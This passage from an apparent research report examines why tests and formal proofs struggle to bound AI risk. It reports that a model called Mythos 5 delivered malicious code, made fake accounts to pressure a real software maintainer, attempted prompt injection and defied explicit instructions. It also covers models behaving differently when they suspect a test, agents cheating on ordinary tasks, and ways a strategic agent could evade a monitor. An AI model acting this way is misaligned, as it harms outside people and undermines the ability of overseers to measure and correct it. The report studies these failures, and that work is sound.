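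The most detailed evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models cybersecurity exercises in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Among Anthropic's later models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none.

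The later models were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't confidently attribute the large apparent improvement to better alignment. For the same reason, Opus 5.5's clean record doesn't support a bound like the one from 300 runs.

Measuring r is also hard. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question itself may have suggested the answer, so the true share is unclear and may not even lie between these figures.

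Models also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 an exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

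Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

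A guarantee based on the model's answers to questions would have failed here, because those answers poorly predicted what it did during a long task. Other models' answers also differed from their behavior, but to a lesser degree.

None of this proves that models behave well in tests to gain something. Training may have taught them a fixed rule of being careful in situations that look like tests. The bound fails either way, because the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

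Developers can make tests look more like real use, which should make them harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts misbehaviour by simulating internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. But recorded traffic shows how people and other agents treated an earlier model, so it can't show how they will treat the new one once they know how it behaves.

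### What a cheating rate can predict

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

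A developer can't use an average cheating rate of 0.8% as the ε in a chance constraint. Over 25 scenarios, that average could mean that the agent cheats in about one run in 125 in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose work resembles that one scenario faces a 20% cheating rate.

The test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which shows how consistently a model behaves in that scenario but doesn't add new kinds of situations. If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of all ordinary tasks, a model that cheated in none of them could still cheat in up to 11% of other scenarios, at 95% confidence. But the scenarios aren't a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers designed them.

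Counting cheats is difficult as well. The US standards agency NIST warns that its counts show what its detection tool found and are not absolute claims about any model's behaviour. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants opportunities to cheat and uses software to detect when a model takes them. This makes the count more trustworthy for the planted cheats, though a model may find others.

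A model's rate in one test can be a very poor guide to its rate in another. Two tests of whether OpenAI's models go beyond the limits of a cybersecurity task even ranked them in opposite orders:

| Model | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 32% |

OpenAI measured how often a model went beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. AISI counted attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders in the 100 scenarios described above. In an earlier report, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI also found more unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra than by the older model.

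In 89% of the AISI runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with real targets. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Cawley (2026) reports on Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Inferring worse behaviour when more is at stake seems reasonable if the cheating rate is high. A company that sees a rate of 62.8% has good reason not to let the agent handle money unsupervised. A low rate is a weaker reason to certify an agent, because the scenarios contain no opponent that searches for situations in which the agent cheats or can be tricked.

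### Guaranteed Safe AI

Instead of relying on tests, a developer could try to prove that a system is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this for AI systems above some threshold of risk or capability, and want developers to bear the burden of demonstrating safety. Their approach has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
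2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, either with certainty or with a stated probability.

With a probability, the result is a chance constraint:

P(unsafe, given the world model and the policy) ≤ ε

This would solve two of the problems above. A proof covers every situation in the world model, so it doesn't matter whether the system can recognise a test. And if the proof covers everything an opponent could do in the model, no search will find a failure there.

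Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The programme aimed to build tools for writing world models and checking proofs, and to try them in areas such as energy networks.

The main difficulty for this report's question is that the world model has to include other agents, and some of them will respond to the certified system. A designer can represent them in several ways:

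| Other agents in the world model | Who the proof covers | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities from past records | Agents who behave as they did before | They adapt to the new policy |
| Players with stated payoffs | Agents who want what the model assumes and choose as it predicts | They want something else or follow another equilibrium |
| Anything within stated limits | All agents who stay within the limits | No useful plan may satisfy the specification |

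Car designers have the same choices, even with a proof. A verifier can confirm that a car is safe among drivers who leave four-second gaps, but not that those drivers will keep doing so.

Supporters can reply that a world model can include a range of possible responses instead of a single prediction, and that the proof can cover the worst of them. This works if the range is wide enough to include what others will actually do and narrow enough to leave the system something useful to do. In the cut-in example, a designer could allow for a mean gap anywhere from 3 to 4 seconds, but someone would still have to justify the lower limit of 3 seconds.

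Another reply is to start with problems where other agents can affect the system only through a narrow channel. A proof about a program that reads messages can cover every possible message up to a given length, so it holds whether the sender is a casual attacker or an AI with a million attempts. This worst-case guarantee sacrifices little here, because the program can reject bad messages.

The attack on the software maintainer shows how an opponent could get around such a proof. Besides trying to trick other AI coding assistants with a prompt injection, Mythos 5 tried to persuade the maintainer to accept different code, which a proof about the old code wouldn't cover. If the project required a new proof for every change, persuading the maintainer would no longer be enough. The attacker would have to get the specification changed or find a harm that the specification left out.

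A system can also watch for signs that its world model is wrong and switch to a simpler, safer policy if they appear. This is sensible for faults and slow changes, but a strategic agent can get around it in two ways. It can behave as the model predicts until deviating would benefit it most, like the opponent who allowed 900 correct predictions before causing 100 misses. Or, if the safer policy is to stop or give way, it can trigger the switch on purpose and benefit from the result.

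The bound for departures from an equilibrium, ε + δ, shows how much the world model matters. Suppose the verifier proves a risk of at most 0.01% per trip, but on 5% of trips some other agent does something outside the world model. The designer can then promise only that the risk is at most 5.01% per trip. Proving a bound ten times smaller would reduce that figure to 5.001%, while halving the share of trips with unmodelled behaviour would reduce it to 2.51%.
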